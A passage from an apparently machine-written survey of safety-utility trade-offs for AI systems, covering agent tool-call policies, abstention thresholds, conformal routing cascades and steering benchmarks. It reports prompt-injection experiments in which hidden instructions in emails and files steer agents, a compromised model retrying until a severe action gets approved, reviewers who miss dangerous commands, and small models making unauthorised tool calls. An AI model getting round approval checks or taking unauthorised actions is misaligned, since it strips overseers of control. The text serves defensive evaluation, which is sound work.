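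Retries also give dangerous actions more chances to get through. If three versions of a dangerous command each have a 17% chance of slipping through, there is a 43% chance that at least one does. Anthropic therefore stops the agent after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) simulate the trade-off in setting such a limit. With human approval as the only safeguard and no limit on requests, a compromised model always got a severe action approved. Allowing two requests per task cut the chance of approval to 37% and lowered the completion of harmless tasks by 0.1 points. Allowing one cut the chance to 17% but lowered completion by 4.1 points. These figures depend on assumptions about how often reviewers make mistakes.

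Agents may recover less often than the example with $r = 0.9$ suggests. Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models on simulated customer-service tasks. The models completed 72.7% of the tasks without a policy and 68.9% when told only that a denied call hadn't run. When also told which rule the call broke and given a hint, they completed 70.9%, though the improvement could be chance. They eventually carried out 5.5% of the denied actions without the rule and hint, and 9.1% with them. Many of the denials were correct, so these percentages don't give a value for $r$, which concerns only wrong blocks.

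### Five policy packs

Sigdel and Baral measured the trade-off with five sets of rules, or policy packs, each stricter than the last. They ran every pack on five groups of tasks, such as editing files and building software, at three levels of tool failure and with three random seeds. That makes 225 runs, or 45 per pack. In each run, a program replayed stored sequences of tool calls on simulated tools, without using a language model. The program made 20% of the eligible calls unsafe and added failures such as timeouts.

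A run in the table is successful if it finished within its budget and without violating the policy. The last column is the number of calls made divided by the number needed, so a high value means many retries.

| Pack | What it adds | Unsafe calls blocked | Successful runs | Harmless calls blocked | Calls made per call needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | No rules | 0 | 0.356 | 0 | 3.77 |
| P1 | Checks on the type and permitted values of arguments | 0 | 0.356 | 0 | 3.34 |
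| P2 | Lists of allowed and forbidden tools | 0 | 0.356 | 0 | 3.34 |
| P3 | Limits on what arguments may contain, and budgets | 0.597 | 0.133 | 0.067 | 1.69 |
| P4 | Approval for risky calls, and removal of secrets from output | 0.681 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 1.38 |

Dividing the prevention gained by the success lost gives an exchange rate for each step:

$$\text{P2 to P3: } \frac{0.597 - 0}{0.356 - 0.133} \approx 2.7, \qquad \text{P3 to P4: } \frac{0.681 - 0.597}{0.133 - 0.067} \approx 1.3.$$

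The step to P3 adds 2.7 points of prevention for each point of success lost, and the step to P4 adds 1.3. A paper that compared only P0 with P4 would report an average of about 2.4. Its readers would not learn that P3 gives most of the prevention for a smaller loss of success, or that P4 halves the number of successful runs remaining under P3.

The first three packs share one operating point because most of the unsafe calls were well-formed calls to permitted tools. For example, a file path that leads out of the project folder is still valid text, so neither a type check nor a list of permitted tools catches it. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the sample configuration also injects invalid arguments, such as a negative time limit, which P1 should have caught. Either those errors didn't count as unsafe or the check didn't work as described. If retries and delay also count, P2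 dominates P0, since it needed fewer calls and its slowest responses were slightly faster.

### How far to trust the exchange rate

Only 16 of 45 runs succeeded even with no rules, so a loss of utility would be hard to measure. A run also counts as a failure if it violates the policy, so the success rate mixes utility with safety. A combined score like this can rise while utility falls. In *AgentGuard* (2026), a guard for a coding agent reduced the share of harmless work completed from 49% to 42%, a difference that could be chance, while a score that also required safe behaviour rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

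Replay probably overstates how much the policy reduces task success, because the stored calls can't be changed to work around a denial. If each harmless call has a 6.7% chance of being blocked and any block makes the run fail, tasks with about 14 such calls would fail often enough to explain the whole drop from P2 to P3. Wrong blocks don't explain why successes halve from P3 to P4, because the rate of wrong blocks stays the same. One possible cause is the removal of secrets. Only about one in six of the strings the detector flagged was a real secret, so P4 may have deleted text that later steps needed.

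P3 also introduces argument limits and budgets together. The limits probably do most of the blocking, while the budgets restrict the retries that help a run survive a timeout. An operator who adopted the limits with a looser budget might keep most of the prevention and lose fewer runs. That combination could well dominate P3, but none of the five packs includes it.

The second exchange rate is unreliable because it depends on so few runs. Success fell from six runs to three between P3 and P4, and Sigdel and Baral's paired test gives a p-value of 0.25, as it would for any three changes in the same direction. One fewer failure would have changed the rate from 1.3 to 1.9, and one more would have changed it to 0.9. The evidence for the step from P2 to P3 is stronger, since success fell by ten runs, with a p-value of 0.002.

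P4's approvals were simulated too, and real reviewers can be careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among their approval prompts. Only 13.6% rejected it, while Anthropic's automatic filter blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has an interest in its filter comparing well, but the testers' result is a reason to doubt that an approval step always adds much safety.

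Sigdel and Baral's system has a continuous setting, a risk score above which a call needs approval, but they report no sweep of it. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, sweep a similar one. Their guard model decides whether to run a call, ask the user or refuse, and a threshold shifts the balance between running and asking. The frontier plots needless questions against missed ones. These errors are counted per call, though, and they add up over a task, as wrong blocks do. At the setting they label autonomous, the guard asks needlessly about at most 5% of the calls that should run without asking. At 5%, and with independent errors, a task with 20 such calls has a 64% chance of at least one needless interruption.

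### Policies tested on working agents

Aljumaily and colleagues also tested several levels of policy on real models rather than simulated behaviour. Their agents worked on 13 tasks while attackers hid instructions in the emails, files and web pages the agents read. On each of two Qwen2.5 models, they ran each policy 156 times with an attack and 78 times without one. The table gives percentages.

| Policy | Attacks carried out, 1.5B model | Harmless tasks completed, 1.5B model | Attacks carried out, 7B model | Harmless tasks completed, 7B model |
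|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 50 | 86 | 99 |
| List of allowed tools | 42 | 78 | 67 | 99 |
| Simple argument checks | 10 | 73 | 21 | 100 |
| Hardened argument checks | 9 | 68 | 22 | 95 |
| Permissions limited to the task | 1 | 71 | 8 | 99 |

On the 7B model, the strictest policy prevented nearly all attacks with no measurable drop in task completion, although the sample can't rule out a drop of about six points. On the 1.5B model, every policy raised task completion. Without a policy, the model made unauthorised calls of its own in 40% of the harmless runs, and the policies stopped most of these calls. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found the same effect on a customer-service benchmark, where four checks on proposed changes raised task success from 29.6% to 42.0%.

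These results don't contradict Sigdel and Baral's, because they measure an easier case. The policies evidently permitted nearly everything the 13 tasks required, and such policies are easier to write for known tasks than for whatever office staff might ask for next. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a determined attacker would try variations. When the attacks varied in the simulation, the hardened argument checks were clearly better than the simple ones, but the real-model results don't show this difference.

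Sankar and colleagues show that the utility lost under a tighter policy depends on the agent's tasks. They gave agents read-only access on a set of tests covering seven kinds of application. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Overall, attack success fell by about 1.3 percentage points for each point of harmless-task success lost. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely required changes, attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4% while success on harmless tasks stayed at about 75%.

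An operator might therefore do better to fit the policy to the task than to pick one level of strictness. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, had a language model write a policy for each request before the agent saw any untrusted text. Their agent completed an average of 14.0 out of 20 office tasks with no policy, 12.2 with a permissive policy that banned only deletion, and none with a policy that banned all changes. With tailored policies it completed 12.0 and refused to forward confidential emails when the task didn't call for it. The permissive policy didn't prevent such forwarding. The results are preliminary, and the only security test was whether the agent would forward these emails.

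Tailoring a policy to each task can also make it too narrow. On 16 banking tasks, Yu and colleagues compared their fixed rules with Progent, a system that writes new rules for each task. Progent cut successful attacks from 46.5% to 5.6%, but it also cut completion of harmless tasks from 79.2% to 62.5%. The fixed rules did better on both measures, stopping every attack and leaving completion at 70.8%, though with so few tasks the difference in completion could easily be chance.

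## Abstaining or switching models to keep errors under a limit

An abstention rule stops a model from giving answers that are probably wrong, much as a tool policy stops an agent from taking actions that might do harm. When the model's confidence is below a threshold, the system replies "I don't know" or passes the question to a person or a better model.

### Error rate against coverage

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. Plotting the error rate against coverage at every threshold gives an error-coverage curve, which serves the same purpose for abstention as an ROC curve does for a filter.

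One could plot errors as a share of answers or as a share of all questions, and the two rates can differ widely. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, give the example of a model that answers 10 of 100 questions and gets two of them wrong. Its errors are 20% of its answers but 2% of all questions. A user who receives an answer needs to know the error rate among answers. The rate among all questions is easier to control because it can never rise as the threshold gets stricter. If a stricter threshold removed five of the eight right answers and neither of the wrong ones, errors would still be 2% of all questions but would rise to 40% of answers.

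Where to put the threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, no answer is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$. If the answer is right with probability $p$, giving it is worth $p - c(1-p)$ on average, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

The system should answer whenever its confidence exceeds 50% if $c = 1$, 91% if $c = 10$, and 99% if $c = 100$.

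In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) applied these thresholds to a four-billion-parameter model they had trained to state its confidence with each answer. They tested it on 2,538 hard competition problems from the MATH dataset. All figures are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Confidence threshold | Right | Wrong | No answer | Errors as a share of answers |
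|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7 | 11.3 | 0.0 | 11.3 |
| 50 | 87.3 | 7.4 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| 67 | 80.9 | 5.8 | 13.2 | 6.7 |
| 83 | 80.9 | 5.8 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| 91 | 42.7 | 2.6 | 54.7 | 5.7 |

Raising the threshold from 67% to 83% barely changed the results, presumably because the model rarely stated a confidence in that range. Raising it to 91% removed nearly half of the answers, and about 92% of the removed answers were right. The model was slightly underconfident about them, so the formula set the threshold too high. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 10, the 83% threshold scores 0.809 − 10 × 0.058 = 0.229 per question, while the recommended 91% threshold scores only 0.167. The formula gives the best threshold only when stated confidence is accurate, so an operator whose model states inaccurate confidence has to measure the trade-off curve.

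### One set of models under six penalties

In the main experiments in *Honesty over Accuracy*, a model undergoing reinforcement learning earned 1 for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and lost a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. Mohamadi and colleagues trained six copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with penalties from 0 to 20. The task was Knights and Knaves, a type of logic puzzle in which some islanders always lie, the others always tell the truth, and the solver must work out who is who.

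They then scored every model under every penalty, as the share of right answers minus the penalty times the share of wrong ones. The model trained without a penalty had the best score of the six at a penalty of 0, 0.837, but scored −2.36 at a penalty of 20. These two scores imply that about 16% of its answers were wrong, so at any penalty above about 5 it does worse than a system that never answers. The model trained at a penalty of 10 scored 0.559 at a penalty of 20. Fewer than 1% of its answers were wrong, so it can't have scored more than about 0.76 with no penalty. The model trained at a penalty of 20 learned to abstain on every question, so it scored much worse at that penalty than the model trained at 10.

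The ranking also changed on MATH, where the models were larger and the penalties ranged from 0 to 10. The highest score in each column is in bold.

| Penalty in training | Scored at 0 | Scored at 1 | Scored at 2 | Scored at 5 | Scored at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.890** | 0.781 | 0.671 | 0.344 | −0.202 |
| 1 | 0.883 | **0.818** | **0.753** | 0.558 | 0.233 |
| 2 | 0.868 | 0.809 | 0.749 | **0.571** | 0.273 |
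| 5 | 0.841 | 0.785 | 0.729 | 0.561 | 0.282 |
| 10 | 0.640 | 0.615 | 0.591 | 0.516 | **0.392** |

The model trained with a penalty of 10 would rank last by a wide margin on a leaderboard that counted only right answers, but first on one that applied a penalty of 10. Some of the other gaps between models are tiny (0.753 against 0.749), and another training run could easily reverse them. The model trained with a penalty of 5 never ranks first, although no other model dominates it on right and wrong answers.

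The setting in these experiments is fixed in training, so an operator can't adjust it while a model runs. The results are therefore evidence about evaluation rather than about an inference-time control. They show how much a ranking can depend on the weight given to errors.

Mohamadi and colleagues did test one run-time control, stating the penalty in the prompt. They tried it on 11 existing models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 1,273 medical exam questions, none of the models abstained at any penalty up to 100. The largest response was on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% to 21%. A model trained on prompts that stated varying penalties did only a little better. Its abstention rate on MATH rose by 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

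The confidence threshold is a much better control, and the comparison was slightly unfair to it. Mohamadi and colleagues report that, at a penalty of 10, their specially trained model beat the thresholded one by 18.6 points out of 100 when the threshold was set by the formula at 91%. At a threshold of 83%, the margin would have been about 12 points. At a penalty of 2, lowering the threshold from 67% to 50% would have cut the margin from 4.4 points to about 1. Choosing thresholds on the test problems slightly favors the thresholded model, but Mohamadi and colleagues also used those problems to choose which versions of their own models to test.

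### Passing the question on

A model may abstain on some questions that another model could answer. The MATH model trained at a penalty of 10 usually abstained on 878 problems, and the unpenalised model answered 75% of those correctly. (Abstaining was still right at that penalty, since the penalties for 25% wrong answers far outweigh the rewards for the correct ones.) Mohamadi and colleagues therefore arranged the five models in a cascade, from most to least cautious, where each model receives a question only if all the previous ones abstained.

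An operator can change the number of models in the cascade at run time, even though the models are fixed. The last column shows the increase in right answers divided by the increase in wrong ones.

| Models in the cascade | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right answers gained per wrong answer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | – |
| 2 | 82.6% | 5.4% | 12.0% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 86.7% | 6.2% | 7.1% | 4.7 |
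| 4 | 88.5% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 2.9 |
| 5 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.5 |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the operator should stop at four models. The five-model cascade has the highest accuracy, so it would look like the best choice in a paper that reported only accuracy.

### Conformal Arbitrage and its calibration rule

Such a cascade has no mechanism for keeping errors below a chosen level. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds one to a system with two models. The Primary is cheap or especially helpful, while the Guardian is more accurate or more cautious and could be a person.

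The Primary gives each possible answer a score, and the system keeps every answer that scores within $\lambda$ of the top one. If only the top answer remains, the system uses it. Otherwise, the Guardian picks from the remaining answers. For example, if the Primary scores four answers at 0.62, 0.25, 0.08 and 0.05, then with $\lambda = 0.3$ only the top answer remains, so the system uses it. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the Guardian chooses between the top two. A larger $\lambda$ is stricter because it leaves more decisions to the Guardian.

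The rule for setting $\lambda$ comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. It needs $n$ calibration items with known right answers, and a loss for each item that lies between 0 and $B$ and never increases as $\lambda$ grows. If $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the average loss on those items and $\varepsilon$ is the limit, the rule chooses the smallest $\lambda$ for which

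$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \varepsilon.$$

With 500 items, losses between 0 and 1 and a limit of 5%, this becomes

$$\frac{\text{total loss} + 1}{501} \le 0.05,$$

so the total loss can be at most 24.05. If every loss is either 0 or 1, that allows 24 errors. Twenty-five errors would be exactly 5% of 500, but that is one too many. The added 1 stands for the next question, which the rule treats as a certain error. With fewer than 19 calibration items, even a perfect record would fail.

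The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that the order of the questions carries no information. The next question is therefore equally likely to be any of the 501, so its expected loss is their average loss, which the rule keeps at or below 5%. The proof does not assume that either model is good or that its scores are accurate probabilities.

### Results against random routing

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 684 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, with GPT-4.1 nano as the Primary and the larger GPT-4.1 as the Guardian. They calibrated on 400 questions, tested on the other 284, and repeated this with 30 random splits. They compared the method with a router that picked a model at random for each question, with the odds set so that it cost the same on average.

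| Limit | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions | Questions sent to the Guardian | Accuracy compared with random routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 55.9% | $0.032 | 0% | – |
| 25% | 62.1% | $0.188 | 28% | −1.1 points |
| 20% | 67.2% | $0.234 | 34% | +1.9 |
| 15% | 71.4% | $0.302 | 45% | +2.9 |
| 10% | 76.6% | $0.407 | 62% | +3.1 |
| 5% | 80.6% | $0.521 | 79% | +1.6 |
| Guardian only | 83.3% | $0.620 | 100% | – |

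The method has a small advantage over random routing, which disappears at the loosest limit. On MMLU it gained at most 1.8 points, and it lost half a point at both the 5% and the 25% limit. It clearly beat random routing on both datasets at the 10% limit but did worse on both at 25%, so the result of a paper that tested only one limit would have depended on which it chose.

The loss probably occurs because a small $\lambda$ often removes the right answer from the shortlist given to the Guardian. Overman and Bayati also let the Guardian choose from all four options, which beat random routing by 2.0 to 5.2 points at every limit. At a limit of 25%, this version reached 68.7% accuracy for $0.206, which dominates the standard version at 20%. They kept the standard version as their default because real tasks may have far more than four options, and because a shortlist prevents the Guardian from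 choosing without using the Primary's strengths.

They also tested a trade-off between helpfulness and safety, on 3,552 prompts that each came with two replies, one more helpful and the other safer. GPT-4.1 was the Primary and judged only helpfulness. Without a Guardian, the chosen replies were on average 0.676 levels worse than the safer ones on a four-level severity scale. With a Guardian and a limit of 0.30, the average was 0.245, and the system chose the more helpful reply 32.5% of the time instead of 51.9%. Random routing with the same average severity would have chosen it 3.7 percentage points less often. But the Guardian was a rule that used the human severity labels, which a live system wouldn't have. The Primary also did little better than chance at picking the reply that people found more helpful, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much helpfulness a good system would lose.

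### What the guarantee covers

In the TruthfulQA test, the limit applies only to questions that the Guardian would have answered correctly. A 5% limit means that accuracy falls, on average, by at most five points compared with always using the Guardian. The Guardian itself was wrong on about 17% of questions, and the whole system was wrong on 19% at the 5% limit, so an operator would be wrong to tell customers that errors stay below 5%.

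The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular deployment can exceed the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their rule on detecting tumours in images, with a 10% limit on the share of tumour pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results were roughly normal, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%, though partly through chance in the test images. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) makes the same criticism and points to a stricter guarantee, which holds with a chosen probability for the particular deployment. To be 95% sure that a single threshold has a true error rate below 5%, an operator could accept only about 16 errors in 500, instead of the 24 allowed by the average guarantee.

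A system can meet an average error limit and still do badly on one subject. For example, a system that gets 32% of medical questions wrong and 2% of everything else meets a 5% limit if medical questions are a tenth of its traffic. *RouteNLP* (2026), which uses a similar rule to decide when to pass a question to a larger model, warns that its guarantee doesn't hold for each query and recommends monitoring the system after launch.

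If the questions change after calibration, the guarantee no longer applies. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a correction for cases where the operator knows or can estimate how the mix of questions has changed. Their method can also cover attacks by calibrating on the worst version of each input, but only within a set of changes specified in advance. Neither approach covers someone who searches for questions on which the Primary is confidently wrong. Agents are also difficult to cover, because each step depends on the ones before it. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) describes a method for deciding at each step whether a small model should hand over to a larger one. Its confidence scores are meant to be accurate only on average, and it gives no bound on errors.

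Some of the controls discussed earlier do not meet the requirement that the loss never increases with strictness. In the steering sweeps, the concept score on SmolLM3 rose and then fell as the strength increased, so a loss based on that score would fall and then rise. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their rule can fail almost completely on such losses. They suggest replacing each loss with the worst loss at that setting or any stricter one, which restores the guarantee but is very conservative if the loss curve turns sharply. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) looks for weaker conditions under which a guarantee still holds.

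In all of the *Conformal Arbitrage* experiments, a system chooses from a short list of answers. Overman and Bayati say that free text would need specially designed losses, and someone would have to decide what counts as an error in prose.

### Whether a limit makes the frontier unnecessary

A guaranteed limit arguably removes the need for the rest of the frontier. If a contract allows 5% errors, settings that exceed 5% are forbidden and much stricter ones waste money. Overman and Bayati prove that, under some smoothness assumptions, their choice of $\lambda$ comes close to the best utility that any threshold on the score gap can achieve within the limit, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. A limit also means the same thing for every method, unlike a steering strength, so it allows fair comparisons. Raj's accuracy budgets have the same appeal.

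This is a good argument when someone has already set the limit for sound reasons. Usually someone still has to choose the limit, and the rule doesn't provide a way to do so. When Angelopoulos and colleagues applied their method to question answering, they set the limit at 0.3 because answers at that level were typically nearly correct, which they could only know by looking at results. Sun and colleagues report their main comparison at a limit of 45% wrong answers, which few operators would accept, and their method might not keep its advantage at 5%.

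To choose a limit sensibly, an operator needs to know how much a stricter one costs. In the TruthfulQA results, tightening the limit from 25% to 20% added about five points of accuracy for under a cent per point per 1,000 questions. Tightening it from 10% to 5% added four points at about three times that price per point. The total cost is trivial here, but it would matter if the Guardian were a doctor. Overman and Bayati's proof covers only the threshold, so it leaves open which method to use. Showing the Guardian all four options improved the results at every limit.

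An operator who calibrates at ten limits to see the whole frontier, then keeps the limit with the best results, has used the calibration data to make a choice that the proof doesn't account for. *CopRoute* (2026) notes that selecting among procedures after calibrating them can invalidate the guarantee. Sun and colleagues avoid this by building candidate settings on one set of data, choosing between them on another, and checking the winner on a third. An operator could similarly draw the frontier on one set of questions, pick a limit from it, and then calibrate on questions not used to make that choice, though this would require more labelled questions.

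## Benchmarks that test one fixed setting on purpose

An operator who has calibrated a threshold or picked a steering strength still has to run the system at one value. Some researchers therefore build benchmarks that deliberately test each control at a single setting.

### The case for a single setting

Users get answers produced at whatever setting the operator chose, so they care about how that setting performs on everything they might send, including odd or hostile requests.

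Retuning a control for each test makes it look more reliable than it is. Suppose a control strength of 1 produces the intended behaviour on 80% of ordinary prompts and 50% of role-play prompts, while a strength of 2 produces it on 60% and 75% respectively. A researcher who retunes for each test reports 80% and 75%. An operator can't get both results, because they have to set the strength before knowing which kind of prompt will arrive.

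An operator also has to decide whether to release the product, and a pass or fail result helps with that more directly than a curve. Separate pass marks also have an advantage over AxBench's combined score, because a high score on one measure can't make up for failing another.

### Three gates in FaithSteer-BENCH

*FaithSteer-BENCH*, from March 2026, follows this reasoning. Its main results cover four ways of building a steering vector, eight behaviours and four models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-7B. All the questions are multiple choice.

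For each model and method, the developers searched calibration data for a layer and strength that balanced control against coherent output. For contrastive activation addition (CAA), they tried strengths from −2 to 2 and chose 1 on all four models. For the other three methods, they searched up to 24 and chose 20 on every model except Gemma-7B, where they chose 2. They then froze these settings and applied three gates:

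- **Controllability.** The model must give the target answer an average probability of at least 0.70, which must also be at least 0.15 higher than without steering. It must choose that answer at least 5 percentage points more often, and the variance of the gain across questions must be at most 0.02.
- **Utility preservation.** Average accuracy on four general benchmarks may fall by at most 2 points.
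- **Robustness.** In each of six stress tests, the target answer must keep at least 80% of its normal probability.

One stress test builds the steering vector from a tenth of the examples. The others give the model a role, add a rule that may conflict with the steering, relabel options A and B as 1 and 2, translate the question into Chinese, or encode it in Base64, which makes text look like random characters.

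All six tests were run only on refusal, and only with CAA and ITI (inference-time intervention, which here uses a direction taken from a trained classifier). The final verdicts therefore cover eight combinations. Seven of the eight meet the 5-point condition, which the table leaves out.

| Model and method | Target probability (at least 0.70) | Gain (at least 0.15) | Variance (at most 0.02) | Accuracy change in points (at least −2) | Lowest share kept under stress (at least 0.80) |
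|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CAA | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.05 | +1.50 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-7B, ITI | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.11 | −11.25 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-13B, CAA | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.03 | −0.50 | 0.64 |
| Llama-2-13B, ITI | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.03 | −6.00 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CAA | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −1.75 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ITI | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.01 | −7.25 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-7B, CAA | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.02 | +0.25 | 0.83 |
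| Gemma-7B, ITI | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.03 | −5.25 | 0.72 |

All eight combinations fail the controllability gate, so none passes all three gates. CAA passes the utility gate with every model, while ITI passes it with none. Only CAA on Gemma-7B passes the robustness gate. The other behaviours fail the first gate too. In the results without stress, none of the 128 combinations of behaviour, model and method meets all four of that gate's conditions.

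### Five kinds of task in RealControlBench

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, test steering on tasks closer to everyday use. They used three models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) in five domains:

- Following a format rule, such as writing in lowercase, that the prompt doesn't mention.
- Deciding whether to call a tool, ask for missing information or decline.
- Solving maths problems more accurately.
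- Writing shorter solutions without losing accuracy.
- Judging whether a command that an agent proposes is safe.

Most of the scores either combine control with task performance or are reported alongside a measure of it. A lowercase answer counts only if it is coherent and answers the question. In the follow-up test for tool use, the model must first ask or decline correctly, then make the right tool call once it has what it needs.

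The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B as percentages. PCA and LAT both extract a vector from the main directions in which activations vary, while a linear probe takes its vector from a classifier.

| Control | Format rules followed | Follow-up success | MATH500 accuracy | Change in solution length | Commands judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 13.0 | 81.4 | 0 | 37.2 |
| Prompt | 95.6 | 24.5 | 79.3 | −41.5 | 46.9 |
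| CAA | 38.0 | 18.3 | 83.9 | −3.2 | 41.3 |
| PCA | 38.2 | 16.3 | 83.9 | −2.0 | 47.6 |
| LAT | 38.0 | 18.0 | 82.9 | −2.7 | 48.3 |
| Linear probe | 39.3 | 17.5 | 84.3 | −1.6 | 37.2 |
| ITI | 3.2 | 14.3 | 83.2 | +1.5 | 37.2 |

No method is best on every task. On all three models, a plain instruction in the prompt worked best for format rules and follow-ups. It also shortened solutions the most, though accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points. Where steering beats prompting, the margin is often tiny. LAT judges only four more of 288 commands correctly than prompting does, and both are less accurate than calling every command safe, which would be right 65% of the time.

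The main results give one figure per method, but Cai and colleagues chose the settings differently in different domains. They chose settings on separate data and then froze them only for maths accuracy. There, they picked each configuration on 60 development problems and ran it on 280 new ones from the same dataset, where four of the 16 steered configurations did worse than no steering. They also tried the frozen configurations on two competition sets. On Qwen3-8B, all five steering methods improved accuracy on the 280 problems, but none improved it on the first competition set.

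For each format rule, they tried several settings on 200 questions and reported the best result on those same questions. If 15 settings all had a true success rate of 10%, chance alone could lift the best result by up to 4 points. This favours steering, so it can't explain prompting's large lead. For commands and solution length, they ran their settings directly on the evaluation data. For tool use, they list the settings but give no rule for choosing one. LAT's lead of four commands could easily come from choosing a setting this way.

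### Whether a nearby setting would pass

A failure at one setting may reflect a poor choice of strength. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, CAA and ITI each raised the probability of refusal on Llama-2-7B by 0.12, but ITI lost 11 points of accuracy and CAA lost none. ITI at a strength of 20 moved the activations 64 times as far as CAA at a strength of 1. The paper suggests instead that ITI's vector overlaps more with directions the model needs for other tasks, but the measured overlaps are nearly equal, at 0.086 and 0.078. A weaker ITI setting might have kept much of the control and lost far less accuracy.

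A stronger CAA setting might also have met the condition on gain. If the gain grew in proportion to strength, it would reach 0.18 at a strength of 1.5, but the variance would rise from 0.05 to about 0.11, further above its limit. The developers plotted the target probability at many strengths but gave no matching curves for accuracy or robustness, so readers can't tell whether any strength comes close to passing all three gates. They acknowledge that their single setting doesn't capture the full trade-off.

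The search range can also exclude the best settings. For format rules, Cai and colleagues tried most methods at strengths from 0.5 to 2.5 times the typical length of an activation. For four methods, the weakest setting gave the best lowercase results on all three models, so the best strength may well be below the tested range. On Qwen3-8B, 16% of unsteered answers ended with a question as required, and every steering method reduced that share. On the same scale, the highest usable strength Bhandari and Wade found for an earlier Qwen model was only 0.15.

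Neighbouring settings often behave similarly. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) tested a small Llama model at strengths from 0 to 0.5. Accuracy on two reasoning tasks changed smoothly, was higher than without steering across a broad range of strengths, and began to fall at 0.5. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) used steering to bring models' stated confidence closer to their accuracy. In most of its six combinations of model and dataset, a moderate strength worked best, and stronger steering either didn't help further or made results worse. Testing only the highest strength in either range would have understated the method's benefit.

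In some cases no strength would help. Cai and colleagues measure the angle $\theta$ between the direction in activation space that most increases the target behaviour and the one that most increases utility. A small push that leaves utility unchanged can achieve at most a share $|\sin\theta|$ of the largest possible gain in the target behaviour. That share is all of the gain at 90 degrees, half at 30 degrees, and almost none near zero. Because this holds only for small pushes, and nobody knows the directions exactly in practice, they write that testing a range of strengths "remains necessary".

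### Whether the cut-off decided the result

*FaithSteer-BENCH* uses conservative cut-offs, chosen by inspecting results on separate development data. The utility gate is not very sensitive to this choice, since any limit from 1.75 points up to just under 5.25 would separate CAA from ITI in the same way.

The controllability gate is more fragile. CAA on Gemma-7B narrowly failed it for hallucination, with a target probability of 0.80 and a gain of 0.14, just short of the required 0.15. The accuracies come in steps of 0.02, which suggests that the test used about 50 questions. With that many questions, the gain would have a standard error of about 0.02, twice the shortfall.

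The limit on variance can even fail a perfect control. Suppose that a model already refuses 65% of the requests it should refuse, and steering makes it refuse the other 35% as well. The gain is 0 for most questions and 1 for the rest, so its variance is $0.35 \times 0.65 \approx 0.23$, more than ten times the limit. In the actual results, CAA raised the share of corrigible answers on Llama-2-7B from 58% to 84% with no average loss of accuracy, and failed the gate on variance alone. (The paper prints identical figures for hallucination on this model, so one set is probably a copying error.)

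A more serious problem with the robustness gate is that a control can't pass both gates if the model can't read Base64. With Base64, all eight combinations gave the target answer a probability between 0.46 and 0.51, which is what guessing between two options would produce, so the models probably couldn't read the questions. The first gate requires a normal probability of at least 0.70, and the robustness gate requires at least 80% of the normal value, so the probability with Base64 would have to be at least 0.56.

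CAA on Gemma-7B was the one combination that passed the robustness gate, and it passed because it had started at only 0.58. Its score fell to 0.48 under Base64, lower than the 0.51 for CAA on Llama-2-7B, which failed. Without the Base64 test, seven of the eight combinations would pass.

### Whether another operator should choose differently

CAA ranks above ITI in the verdicts for Gemma-7B because it passes two gates and ITI passes none. But ITI raised the share of refusals from 32% to 74%, while CAA raised it to 54%. The probability of refusal was also at least as high with ITI as with CAA in every stress test except Base64, where both methods apparently performed at chance. An operator running a narrow service that must refuse reliably might accept losing 5 points of general accuracy in exchange for ITI's gains, but an operator of a study assistant probably wouldn't.

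In *RealControlBench*, PCA shortened Llama's maths solutions by 3% and lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 49.0%. LAT shortened them by 20% and lowered accuracy to 30.6%. The two methods could have different trade-offs, or they could have much the same trade-off, with LAT tested at a stronger setting.

### Curves that nobody has stress-tested

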